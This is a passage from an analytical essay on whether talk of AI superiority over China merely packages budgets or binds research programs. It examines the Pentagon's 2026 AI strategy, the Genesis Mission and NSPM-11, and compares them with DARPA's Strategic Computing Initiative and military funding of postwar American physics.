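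Belsunces Gonçalves relies on statements by leading promoters of AGI, which show what they promised but not whether the promises influenced any investor. The paper also treats AGI's feasibility as doubtful, a view that has become less plausible as the systems have improved. It describes longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations, as opponents of regulation, although many of them want much stricter rules for AI. The point about vague promises still holds, because people can promote a real technology with promises too vague to check.

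Genesis is also somewhat vague. Scientific productivity has no agreed measure, and the deadline for the ten-year goal falls after Trump leaves office. Some of its challenges are much more specific, such as building nuclear reactors twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half. IFP wants the department to choose a few goals like these so that Congress can judge the results.

### When the persuaders get their way

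NSC-68 only partly fits the packaging reading. Acheson admitted that he had chosen its language to persuade, but the United States then did much of what the document recommended. It built up its conventional and nuclear forces, sent more troops to Europe and armed its allies. After the Korean armistice in 1953, defense spending settled at over $40 billion a year, about three times its prewar level. Nitze used alarming language to get the larger military he wanted, so the rhetoric differed little from what the government did.

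Exaggeration doesn't prove that superiority language is packaging, because a speaker can exaggerate for effect and still mean it. Even if Wright chose the Manhattan Project comparison because Fleischmann was standing next to him, officials who take the money may later have to show that they are winning a race. A defender of the packaging reading can answer that the Korean War, not Acheson's prose, kept spending high, but spending stayed high after the war ended.

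The purpose of the language therefore reveals little about whether the research has changed, so the evidence has to come from the research itself. The most direct test would compare the 297 Genesis projects with the same teams' work before November 2025. If the language is mainly packaging for budgets, most teams will have kept their questions and methods, apart from changes that better AI would have brought to any laboratory. The Pentagon's $1.3 billion would likewise go mostly to research it had already planned.

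If superiority language is packaging for budgets, scientists should also be able to publish and work with foreign colleagues as freely as before. But AIP reports that in July the House passed a defense bill with an amendment that would bar certain foreign nationals from non-public areas of the national laboratories. The bill still had to pass the Senate.

The hardest test of the packaging argument is whether programs outlast the threat used to justify them. If a later president ends the AI rivalry with China, the grid models and reactor simulations should continue under another name. The defense student loans of 1958 continued this way. Congress eventually renamed them after congressman Carl Perkins, and students kept borrowing until 2017, a quarter of a century after the Soviet Union dissolved.

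## The case that superiority language binds a program

Unlike students who took out defense loans, researchers with a military sponsor usually have to show that their work contributes to defense. Suppose the engineer who won money for her grid model by warning about China has to explain, a year later, how the model helps the United States win. If her funding depends on the answer, she may drop the question she cared about and study how to keep air bases running under attack. On the binding reading, superiority language redirects whole programs in the same way, whatever its authors intended.

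### From a slogan to a deadline

Nobody can carry out "dominance" as an instruction until officials turn it into a purpose in a law or order, and then into requirements, milestones and performance measures. Staff are judged on those measures, so a manager can spend a year trying to meet a delivery date without thinking about China. The process fails if nobody checks the results, or if staff meet the targets by relabeling existing work.

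The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, goes through most of these steps in a six-page AI strategy that Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026. He describes military AI as a race, orders an "AI-first" force, and names seven "Pace-Setting Projects," each with a single accountable leader. In Swarm Forge, elite combat units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution," the steps between finding a target and striking it. GenAI.mil offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. It had already opened in December 2025, so at least some of the list relabels existing work.

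| Hegseth's language | What he ordered | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| "Speed wins" | Measures of how fast each project deploys AI, and a first demonstration to users | Monthly reports, demonstration by July 9, 2026 |
| "Latest and greatest AI models" | New commercial models in use within 30 days of public release | Continuous |
| "As if we were at war" | A "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements | Monthly |
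| "AI-first" | An official in each service and combatant command to build AI into how it fights | February 8, 2026 |
| "Any lawful use" | That wording in every new contract for AI services | July 8, 2026 |

Some of the orders change who has to justify a decision. An official who refuses to give data to the Pentagon's AI office must defend the refusal within seven days. Commanders who run an exercise without meaningful use of AI risk a review of the exercise's funding. Future funding for AI tools will depend mainly on how much people use them and how much they help missions. Usage is much easier to measure than help to missions, so a team that wants to keep its budget has good reason to get people using its tool, whether or not it helps.

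The Barrier Removal Board is the memo's closest equivalent to an extraordinary measure. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes testing and certification as well as slow hiring and contracting, but the board cannot waive a law. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for the Pentagon's program managers, presents the memo's demands for speed alongside binding requirements in the defense act of December 2025. A manager who must satisfy both cannot simply go as fast as possible.

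The Pentagon is also a weak test of the binding reading, because its AI would serve military aims whatever language Hegseth used. The Genesis Mission, a civilian program, is a better test and gives the reading some support. Hegseth planned to use its computing platform, and in June 2026 Trump told the Energy Department to use Genesis to develop AI for national security missions. The department's weapons laboratories might have done the military work anyway, but it is now an assigned task.

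### Control over the models and their makers

Trump gave that instruction in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5. It covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon and promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a growing view in the White House that these agencies were adopting AI too slowly. The memorandum replaced President Biden's, which had lasted less than 20 months.

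NSPM-11 requires reliability and control as well as speed. Trump directs that agencies' AI systems be reliable and controllable, and he defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Agencies must prioritize research on both qualities. Military officers have their own reasons to want them, since they can't use a weapon that ignores orders. Commanders and agency heads also remain accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, although the memorandum gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce that in court.

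Trump wants control over the companies too. No company may have the ability to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or to change it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule addresses the Pentagon's fear in the Anthropic dispute that a supplier might alter its model during a war. It could also force a developer that discovers a dangerous fault to wait for permission to fix it.

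Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* dates the last revision to 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review a weapon before its development and again before troops receive it. Hegseth had 90 days, until September 3, to issue the new version and must now review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

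### What officials had carried out by December

It is unclear whether Hegseth has issued the new directive. On September 23, almost three weeks after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the existing review as in force and mentioned no new version. This is weak evidence that he has not issued one, since an article about weapons reviews would probably have mentioned it. Most of NSPM-11's other deadlines fell on September 3 or October 3. Outsiders may never learn whether agencies met them, because some of the work is classified.

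The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would write the directive's review process into law rather than leave it to Hegseth, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That would put the process beyond the authority of the Barrier Removal Board. The draft would also require that operators be able to stop an autonomous weapon, and it would bar AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so writing priorities into law can bind a program to both caution and speed.

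Progress is more visible in fielding AI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth then ordered a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems.

On September 30 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that a November 30 memo sets milestones for the command, including nominating a commander by January 7 and having it working by October 1, 2027. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, and the Senate committee's draft would require something similar. But if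 Congress does not act, according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary." The planning team is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army.

Funding is harder to track than deadlines. In January Hegseth named two funding sources, the One Big Beautiful Bill of 2025 and a reserve held back from other budgets, but gave no amounts. AI spending is spread across weapons, software and research accounts, so any total depends on what is counted. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, but that figure is a poor measure of AI spending because most of it is for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* finds that the government's latest request maintains or expands AI spending in several areas. But the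 Pentagon's request would cut the budget of its operational testing office, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, by two-thirds.

### Choosing the people

A sponsor can change research by choosing who does it, who reviews it and who uses the results. Scientists who want to work on weapons apply to a weapons program, and some of the others leave. Reviewers who care about speed approve fast projects. After a few years the program may become military in character without anyone explicitly ordering it.

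The Pentagon has already made some of these choices. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth's hope that the new team in his AI office, many of them from the private sector, would be "a magnet" for more people like them. The office's division for responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 positions by February 2026. The January memo probably didn't cause those vacancies, since the Pentagon had reorganized the office the previous August, but they left few people in the division to argue for slowing down.

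Suppliers face the most direct pressure. NSPM-11 directs agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and this extends to subcontractors. An agency can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that using several suppliers would prevent "single points of failure," according to Reuters' *US says it will speed development and use of AI*. Having several suppliers also makes it easier to replace a company that objects to a military use.

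But a sponsor has much less influence over people who can work for someone else. Anthropic kept its limits on Claude despite losing Pentagon business, partly because it had plenty of other customers. The scientists in a single, government-funded AGI program could not turn to another sponsor unless they quit. This is a good reason to expect superiority language to bind such a program more tightly than it binds today's AI companies.

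### Living up to a claim

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig used the term *rhetorical entrapment* in a 2001 article on the European Union's eastward expansion to describe how leaders' past statements can limit what they do later. For decades, Western European governments had described their community as open to all of Europe's democracies. When former communist countries asked to join, several members did not want to bear the cost, but they could not refuse openly without discrediting what they had always said.

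In 2007, Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson described a harsher version, which they called *rhetorical coercion*. A speaker can succeed by leaving an opponent without a reply that the public would accept, even if the opponent's mind doesn't change. Jack Snyder had argued in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that leaders who promote exaggerated claims about security may come to believe them, or may face a public that does, which he called "blowback."

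The businessmen who phoned Trump in May 2026 could hold him to his own policy of AI dominance. But soon after postponing the review of AI models, he approved a similar one and suffered no obvious political damage. Entrapment requires an audience that punishes inconsistency, and most voters already preferred caution to speed. Trump also changes his mind in public more easily than most presidents.

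Critics can use the same mechanism to argue against rapid adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. That may be true, but the memorandum's promises are now Trump's. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense officials, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that this may have led to faulty operations. The lawmakers can ask why systems that Trump wants to be reliable and controllable were neither. Whether officials feel obliged to answer will depend a lot on who controls the committees that can summon them.

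### Rivals who take the claim seriously

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that talk of a race could help start one. Suppose a Chinese planner reads that the United States wants military AI dominance and is building a command for autonomous warfare. The planner requests more drones as a precaution, and American officials cite those drones in their next budget request. The original talk of a race now seems prescient, even though nobody had to lie. A later president who doubted it would have trouble dropping the program, because China would by then have the weapons.

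American policy on lethal autonomous weapons is already conditional on what competitors do. The Congressional Research Service reports that some senior defense leaders have said the United States may have to develop these weapons if its competitors do. If another government has a similar rule, each can wait for evidence that the other is developing them, and then treat the other's preparations as that evidence.

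The loop between American claims and Chinese programs is hard to prove, because China may act for its own reasons. In July 2017 it published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, before most of the American statements. Chinese generals could also learn from American drones and chip controls rather than from speeches. The best evidence would be internal Chinese documents that give American claims as the reason for a program, but outsiders rarely see those. Superiority language probably adds to the rivalry, but nobody can say how much.

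### Whether race talk lowers the bar for safety

Engineers who design nuclear plants or aircraft work to a *risk threshold*, a level of danger above which someone has to act. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an AI race with China is weakening such thresholds for military AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

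They contrast today's practice with that of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered the study of technological risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed a limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought experts should estimate a danger and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept.

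A threshold gives testers something definite to check. Safety engineers grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. The lowest grade allows a failure rate of up to one in ten, the highest no more than one in 10,000. Military AI has no such agreed number. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies instead use general tests of ability and "red-teaming," in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. These tests can show that a model is capable, but not how often it will mistake a bus for a missile launcher in a particular city. In this account, talk of an AI race makes the weaker tests acceptable by making delay seem more dangerous than error.

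The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly a close reading of documents. The paper gives no example of officials accepting a higher failure rate after talk of a race began than they had before. Since nobody had agreed on safety thresholds for AI, it is hard to show that they have fallen, although older military safety standards still apply. Some of the paper's technical claims are also outdated, such as that neural networks cannot solve tasks unlike those in their training data, though a more capable model can still be unreliable in combat.

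Starr developed his limits for civilian power during a nuclear arms race, so a race doesn't always make people careless. But the weapons program was less careful, and in December 1949 the Hanford plant deliberately released radioactive iodine over Washington State in a secret test.

Hegseth has since provided better evidence than anything in the paper, writing in his January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." If "alignment" means how well a model does what people intend, he was accepting more risk for speed. He doesn't define the word, though, and may only have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. Either way, a cabinet member wrote it, which fits poorly with the paper's criticism that technologists have taken such decisions away from government.

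A more convincing test would compare the error rates officials accepted for one kind of system, such as target-recognition software, before and after January 2026. The proposed cut to the testing office would make that comparison harder, because fewer testers would be measuring errors.

### Missed targets and replaced strategies

One objection to the claim that superiority language binds a program is that people in large bureaucracies often ignore strategies. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy replaced one from 2018, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. A year later, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the AI office was still working on a plan to carry out the 2023 strategy. ExecutiveGov reports that the inspectors also found that delays in other basic documents had left the office's role unclear. Hegseth then issued a new strategy.

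The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI is an even better example. It assigns 64 tasks to named organizations and sets yearly targets for completing them. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a summary of a GAO report from October, says that 29 tasks were still unfinished in April 2026. Completion was about 55%, compared with a target of 76% for the previous September. The main working group had gone months without meeting. The AI office counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether its systems had become more trustworthy. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, adds that some AI projects, including weapons, do not closely follow the guidelines.

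So the Pentagon had turned "responsible AI" into tasks and numerical targets, as the first mechanism requires, yet the language constrained it only weakly. A defender of the binding reading would attribute the difference to attention, since Hegseth wants monthly reports on how fast projects move, while the responsible AI plan had no comparable champion. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it means that a program is constrained largely by a leader's interest and less by the written words.

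The record may also be lopsided. The Pentagon announces its successes, whereas GAO looked for unfinished safety work, so the speed targets may have slipped too without outsiders hearing about it.

The Autonomous Warfare Command could outlast Hegseth's strategy. A later defense secretary can cancel the strategy with a signature, but closing a headquarters is much harder once it has a budget and officers whose careers depend on it. The threat would then be institutionalized in the Copenhagen School's sense, because the command would continue without anyone having to keep saying that the country is in a race.

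## What two earlier cases show: Strategic Computing and postwar physics

Hegseth's strategy and the Genesis Mission are too new to show whether superiority language changes a program in the long run. Historians know much more about two Cold War cases, the Strategic Computing Initiative and postwar American physics. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research, launched the initiative in 1983 as an AI and computing program. In physics, military agencies paid for nearly all basic research in American university departments after 1945.

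The packaging and binding readings lead us to expect different things:

| | Packaging reading | Binding reading |
|---|---|---|
| Where the money goes | To the fields and laboratories that researchers already favored | To projects with a military user |
| Who sets technical goals | Researchers, who then describe them in military terms | The sponsor, who then holds researchers to them |
| What managers cut first under pressure | Military showpieces, once they have won the budget | Broad research that no military user is waiting for |
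| What researchers may publish | As much as before | Less, as officials restrict more of the work |

Cuts are probably the best test, because a program with plenty of money can afford both military projects and open-ended research.

### Kahn's idea and Cooper's pitch

DARPA spent an extra $1 billion over ten years trying to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) tells the story from interviews and internal records, because DARPA commissioned the book. The agency later withdrew its support because a new office director feared that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. The historians finished the book without ever getting full access to the files.

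The original idea for Strategic Computing came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the protocols behind the Internet. The federal government paid for about two-thirds of American computer research in the 1950s, but only about 15% by the time Kahn took over the office in 1979. He thought that microchips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for major advances, and he wanted to fund them broadly. He expected useful applications to follow but didn't want to name them in advance, which he compared to asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they left.

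DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, liked the idea but doubted he could sell it in that form. People he consulted in Congress told him that a request for $600 or $700 million needed a clear payoff. Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist new to the agency, rewrite the plan around military uses in the late summer of 1983, while Kahn was in the hospital for surgery. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* suggests that Cooper understood how uncertain research is but accepted that a bigger budget required this kind of pitch.

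Conway's version included a project for each service, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* points out: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy. It also reversed Kahn's logic. Kahn expected better chips to lead to better computers and then to better AI, for which someone would find uses. Conway's plan started with the military uses and worked back from them to the AI they required, the computers DARPA needed to run it, and the chips for those computers.

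The program's backers shifted between Japan and the Soviet Union as the enemy. In 1982 Kahn justified the program by pointing to Japan, which had announced a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers. His May 1983 draft named the Soviet Union instead. Cooper then cited Japan again when he spoke to Congress, where members were already worried about losing another industry. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted. He and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and heading in the wrong direction.

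This is very clear evidence of packaging. Cooper also inflated the threat, since his public account of the danger was much worse than his private one. In 1985 a participant at a conference on the program called it "already a success" because "We've got the money."

### Where the money went

In fiscal 1984, its first full year, the program spent $49.1 million. Only 14.7% went to the military applications and 13% to AI. More than half paid for microelectronics and for shared equipment and services, as Kahn had wanted from the start. Universities received 43% of the money and industry 48.4%.

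These shares favor the packaging reading, with two complications. Roland and Shiman explain that the applications were still being planned and that their share would grow once expensive development work began. And most of the microelectronics money, though budgeted as "technology base" research, served a specific military need. It went to pilot production lines for gallium arsenide chips, which withstand the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion better than silicon chips do.

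In 1984 Cooper moved the gallium arsenide work from Strategic Computing to the new office for President Reagan's missile defense plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative, along with other research he wanted out of DARPA. He thought missile defense would not work and might drain money from better projects. By the end of fiscal 1986, microelectronics accounted for only 4% of Strategic Computing's spending.

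One program manager, Barry Leiner, avoided the new money altogether. He was funding the networking research that would contribute to the Internet, which fitted Kahn's plan perfectly. But he already had enough money, and he worried that a billion-dollar program would attract scrutiny and opposition. His decision suggests that judging the effect of superiority language only from the program that used it can mislead, because some of the researchers with the most freedom may have stayed out.

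### A vehicle with an audience

Under the 1983 plan, the autonomous land vehicle would be able to drive 50 kilometers across country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, scout a target and report back. The aerospace company Martin Marietta got the job of building it. In late 1984 DARPA added a public demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one originally scheduled. Roland and Shiman think the agency may have wanted it to coincide with congressional budget hearings.

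Martin's engineers could not risk experimental technology on that schedule, so they bought most of the components off the shelf. The vehicle covered about a kilometer of paved road in just under 18 minutes. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before, although the rules let it drive blind for up to a quarter of the distance. In November the vehicle managed a sharp curve and reached 10 kilometers an hour on the straight stretches.

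DARPA had intended the vehicle's needs to guide university research on computer vision, and that research to improve the vehicle. But the universities signed their contracts late. Carnegie Mellon and Rochester got theirs in January 1985, MIT in August, and Columbia only in 1986. Meanwhile, Martin's engineers were finding it hard to make a computer detect a road. The system was disrupted by shadows, asphalt patches, dirt tracked onto the pavement and, in the fall, low sun glittering off pebbles in the surface. A method that worked on flat ground failed on hills, and one that worked on hills failed on curves.

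By then DARPA had added a yearly technology review to the demonstrations. Martin was also supposed to use the vehicle for experiments, but the demonstrations came to dominate because officials felt the program's showpiece could not be allowed to fail in public.

The promised application therefore constrained the research, but did not tie it to the Army's needs, since no soldier had asked for a vehicle that could follow a paved road near Denver. Cooper had offered Congress a vehicle to win the budget, and DARPA then had to keep showing Congress and the press a vehicle that moved. I think the most useful finding from this episode is that a promise made to win funding also limited what researchers could do, because the two are usually presented as alternatives.

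Carnegie Mellon worked on the same problem with its own vehicles and fewer public deadlines. It carried on after DARPA gave up on Martin's vehicle in the late 1980s, and in 1995 one of its cars steered itself for about 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego.

### Pilots and fleet commanders

The pilot's associate was supposed to help a fighter pilot with everything from monitoring the hydraulics to choosing tactics. It began slowly, with two small contracts in 1984 to define what the system should do and an advisory panel that included fighter pilots. Its designers had to plan around technology that did not exist. For example, they needed software that understood speech in a noisy cockpit and programs that could simulate 100 seconds of flight in 20 seconds by 1993. Teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas eventually got versions working in simulators, but the Air Force never put the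 system into its fighters. The Army later developed a similar assistant for helicopters.

DARPA changed the goals of its battle management program almost immediately. The 1983 plan described a naval system that would estimate where enemy forces were, propose strikes, simulate the results and explain its reasoning. Within a year, DARPA had split the program into projects for a fleet command center, for carrier groups and for the Army's land battles. The fleet command center project moved fastest, with five contracts in 1984, and gave officers at Pacific Fleet headquarters working tools for assigning ships. DARPA's later research on planning produced DART, a program the military used to schedule transport during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Officials later said DART had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in 30 years.

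Of the three, battle management best fits the binding reading, in the ordinary sense of "binding", because its users were serving officers who could say what they needed and would notice if they didn't get it.

Strategic Computing's planners had not listened much to the armed services. Researchers at DARPA had set the military goals themselves, largely to have something to sell. When the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the military uses of new computers in 1984, two of its most experienced members dissented. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the plan favored glamorous ideas over achievable ones. Robert Everett, who ran the defense research company MITRE, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than faster computers.

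### What survived

Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left DARPA in 1985, the year Congress passed a law to force down the federal deficit. In 1987 a new head of the computing office, Jack Schwartz, decided that much of AI was not ready and cut it heavily. Parallel computing did much better. By 1993 DARPA had dropped "machine intelligence" as a goal and was pursuing "high performance computing," with a set of "grand challenges." Roland and Shiman found that the strategy and even the tactics stayed the same.

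Neither reading fully fits the cuts. DARPA dropped the vehicle, its military showpiece, as the packaging reading would predict. But it also cut AI, the part of the technology base that had attracted the most excitement, and kept machines that both weapons designers and weather forecasters could use. Schwartz seems to have chosen mainly what he thought would work. Gwern's *ARPA and SCI* likewise suggests that many of the program's goals were premature, in which case no framing could have made them achievable at the time.

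The publication record supports the view that the military framing was packaging. University teams described their road-following methods in ordinary journals and at conferences. In September 1985, Reagan signed a directive to keep the results of federally funded basic research unrestricted as far as possible, and to use classification when officials needed to control such research.

DARPA had controlled AI researchers much more tightly a decade earlier, without any talk of a race. In 1970 Congress had told the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct relationship to a military function. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, took this requirement seriously. He remembered AI researchers telling him to "get the money to the good people and don't ask any questions," which he called irresponsible. He read the funding orders himself, insisted on products and milestones, and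 cut speech research sharply when it missed its targets.

Before Heilmeier, the computing office spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applied research. Under him, the proportions roughly reversed. Kahn's networking projects did well because the military could already use them.

### Who chose the questions in physics

Historian Paul Forman's 1987 article *Behind Quantum Electronics* describes how military money changed American physics between 1940 and 1960. Kaiser (2020) gives its central figures in an MIT lecture. Funding for basic physics research grew about 25-fold in the 15 years from just before the Second World War. In 1949, defense-related agencies supplied 96% of the money for such research at universities. By 1954 their share had reached 98%, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

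Forman argued that physicists thought they were using the military to pay for their own science, while the military was drawing them toward techniques and devices it could use. For example, the study of how atoms and molecules absorb and emit radiation led to better clocks, amplifiers and eventually lasers, and the physicists who did this work came to see it as fundamental physics. Forman did not argue that generals told physicists what to study.

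The naming of the field gives Forman some support, because a sponsor's request helped turn a set of techniques into a recognized specialty. According to a 1988 article in Physics Today, the Office of Naval Research asked Charles Townes, the inventor of the maser (a device that amplifies microwaves and preceded the laser), to organize a conference on the technological uses of such research. Townes and his committee scheduled it for September 1959 and called it "Quantum Electronics," a name that drew on both physics and engineering.

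Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 in *Cold war and hot physics*. He agreed that defense agencies were the main patrons of American science from 1945 to 1957, but found that physics flourished and diversified under them, with particle physics growing alongside the branches that were directly useful for defense. He also objected to the idea that military money had distorted physics, because it assumes that an undistorted physics would have developed without that money. Physics has always depended on someone's money and interests, so historians have no pure version to compare it with.

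### What a 96% share can prove

Forman and Kevles agree about who provided the funding but disagree about what it did. A share of 96% proves that physicists depended on defense agencies, but historians can't tell from it what physicists would have studied otherwise. Such a high share also makes that question harder to answer, because almost no physicists had civilian funding and could serve as a comparison.

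The figure also counts the Atomic Energy Commission as a defense agency, which is reasonable because the commission was responsible for nuclear weapons. But the commission was also the main sponsor of the large particle accelerators. Kaiser describes how physicists at these machines found so many new particles in the early 1950s that people joked about a discovery every month. The "military" 96% therefore includes some of the research with the least obvious military use. The physicists chose most of the questions they studied, though an official could argue that accelerators trained physicists whom the country might need in a war.

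Individual projects are just as hard to classify. According to a 1993 article in Physics Today, potential military uses motivated much of the early funding for laser research, but the scientists were more excited about extending the maser to higher frequencies. The article shows a maser that Townes and two colleagues built at Columbia University. In 1957 they mounted it on a radio telescope on the roof of the Naval Research Laboratory, where it became the first maser to amplify signals for radio astronomy.

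Contemporaries were no clearer. In *Physics, physicists, and security*, Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote that much of American physicists' working time over the previous 15 years had been related to national security "in one way or another," a description that both Forman and Kevles could accept.

Kevles is right that we can't rerun history, but CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, offers a partial comparison. European governments founded it in 1954, and its convention rules out military work. Its physicists asked much the same questions as their American colleagues, which suggests that those questions did not originate with defense funding. But CERN's founders wanted to catch up with the American laboratories, so their choices were not independent of American ones.

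Forman's case is stronger on how many physicists worked on which topics. Military money directly affected the size of the discipline. Optica, the optics society, recounts that President Eisenhower cut military research spending in 1953 and that universities shrank their programs in response. Boston University closed its optics laboratory, and some of its staff became the core of a new company. The money returned after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Kaiser finds that after the war the number of new physics doctorates rose about twice as fast as the number in all fields combined, and later fell more sharply than in any other field.

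A patron can therefore change a discipline by funding ten people to work on masers and two to work on something else, even if all ten are following their own curiosity. That seems to me to reconcile most of what Forman and Kevles found, though it leaves open whether a civilian patron would have chosen better.

### When the language binds

The two cases suggest that superiority language matters less than the institutional arrangements around it. Who decides whether to renew funding probably matters most. Heilmeier could end a project that missed a target, and AI researchers changed their work. In the first years after the war, the Navy's program officers mostly judged physicists by the quality of their science, so physicists could promise to strengthen the nation and then return to their own research questions.

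How specific the promise was also matters. The Office of Naval Research began in 1946 with instructions to "plan, foster, and encourage scientific research" for future naval power, as Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* notes. Those instructions set no target that it could miss. DARPA, however, had promised a vehicle that would drive 50 kilometers across country, so any congressional aide could ask how far the vehicle could drive so far.

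Researchers with another source of money can refuse unwelcome conditions, as Leiner did. A 1988 Physics Today article describes the opposite situation in the laser industry, where most civilian uses were too risky for companies to fund. The defense firm Hughes had only one real customer, so its researchers could hardly ignore what that customer wanted.

Particle physicists kept control of their agenda in the 1950s even though they had almost no civilian funders, so dependence alone is not enough to take that control away. Their promises were vague and their sponsors were sympathetic. Researchers are most likely to lose control when they depend on one sponsor, have promised that sponsor something definite, and face a reviewer who checks whether they delivered it. Two historical cases can't prove this, and a determined reviewer like Heilmeier can demand definite results even from people who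 never promised any.

### Programs that depend on companies

Kahn missed the rise of the personal computer. While he was planning Strategic Computing, Apple and IBM were starting to sell these machines, which most computer scientists looked down on. Roland and Shiman point out that competition in this market eventually paid for far more research than DARPA's billion dollars did, and took computing in directions Kahn and his colleagues had never imagined. This matters for AI today because a sponsor can't set the course of a technology that other people are paying for.

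Leading AI companies also get most of their money from sources other than the Pentagon, so its January 2026 strategy will probably constrain its own officials more than its suppliers. National laboratory scientists working on the Genesis Mission are much more like the postwar physicists, because the Energy Department funds most of their work and Congress decides each year whether to continue that funding. Language about superiority is therefore more likely to change their research than the design of the next commercial model.

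Publication is a poor test for companies, since they already keep their best methods secret from competitors. If a company publishes less after it signs a defense contract, outsiders can't easily tell whether the Pentagon or competition caused the change. The projects a company protects when it has to cut its budget would reveal more.

The companies' independence also depends on their other customers and on investors. If private money for AI became scarce, a company that had treated the Pentagon as one buyer among many might come to need it as much as Hughes did. The same contract would then have much more influence over what the company's researchers worked on.

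## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

While military agencies were funding American physics after 1945, some of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb campaigned to put it under international control because they thought it endangered everyone, whichever country owned it. In securitization theory's terms, they wanted to make humanity the referent object, but most officials in Washington and Moscow were thinking about protecting their own country. People who warn about advanced AI are now divided in much the same way.

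### Security above the state

*Macrosecuritization* is securitization above the level of the state, for example with all of humanity as the referent object. Buzan and Wæver (2009) developed the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* because their theory had mostly dealt with a middle level, where states and similar groups treat each other as friends or enemies. They had expected most securitization to happen at that level because states can easily present each other as threats, and it is hard to find an audience for security claims about anything much smaller or larger than a state.

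A macrosecuritization can also gather many smaller conflicts under one large one. France and Germany had fought three wars in 70 years, but France and West Germany became allies during the Cold War, partly because both feared the Soviet Union more than each other. But a larger referent object doesn't guarantee cooperation. Each side in the Cold War was protecting its own half of the world and could have destroyed both halves.

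Humanity is especially hard to defend. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, drawing on Buzan and Wæver, suggest that a clear rival strengthens a nation's identity, and humanity has no such rival. It also has no government that could take emergency measures. Anyone who speaks for humanity has to persuade the strongest states, which have their own survival to protect.

### Why appeals for humanity fail

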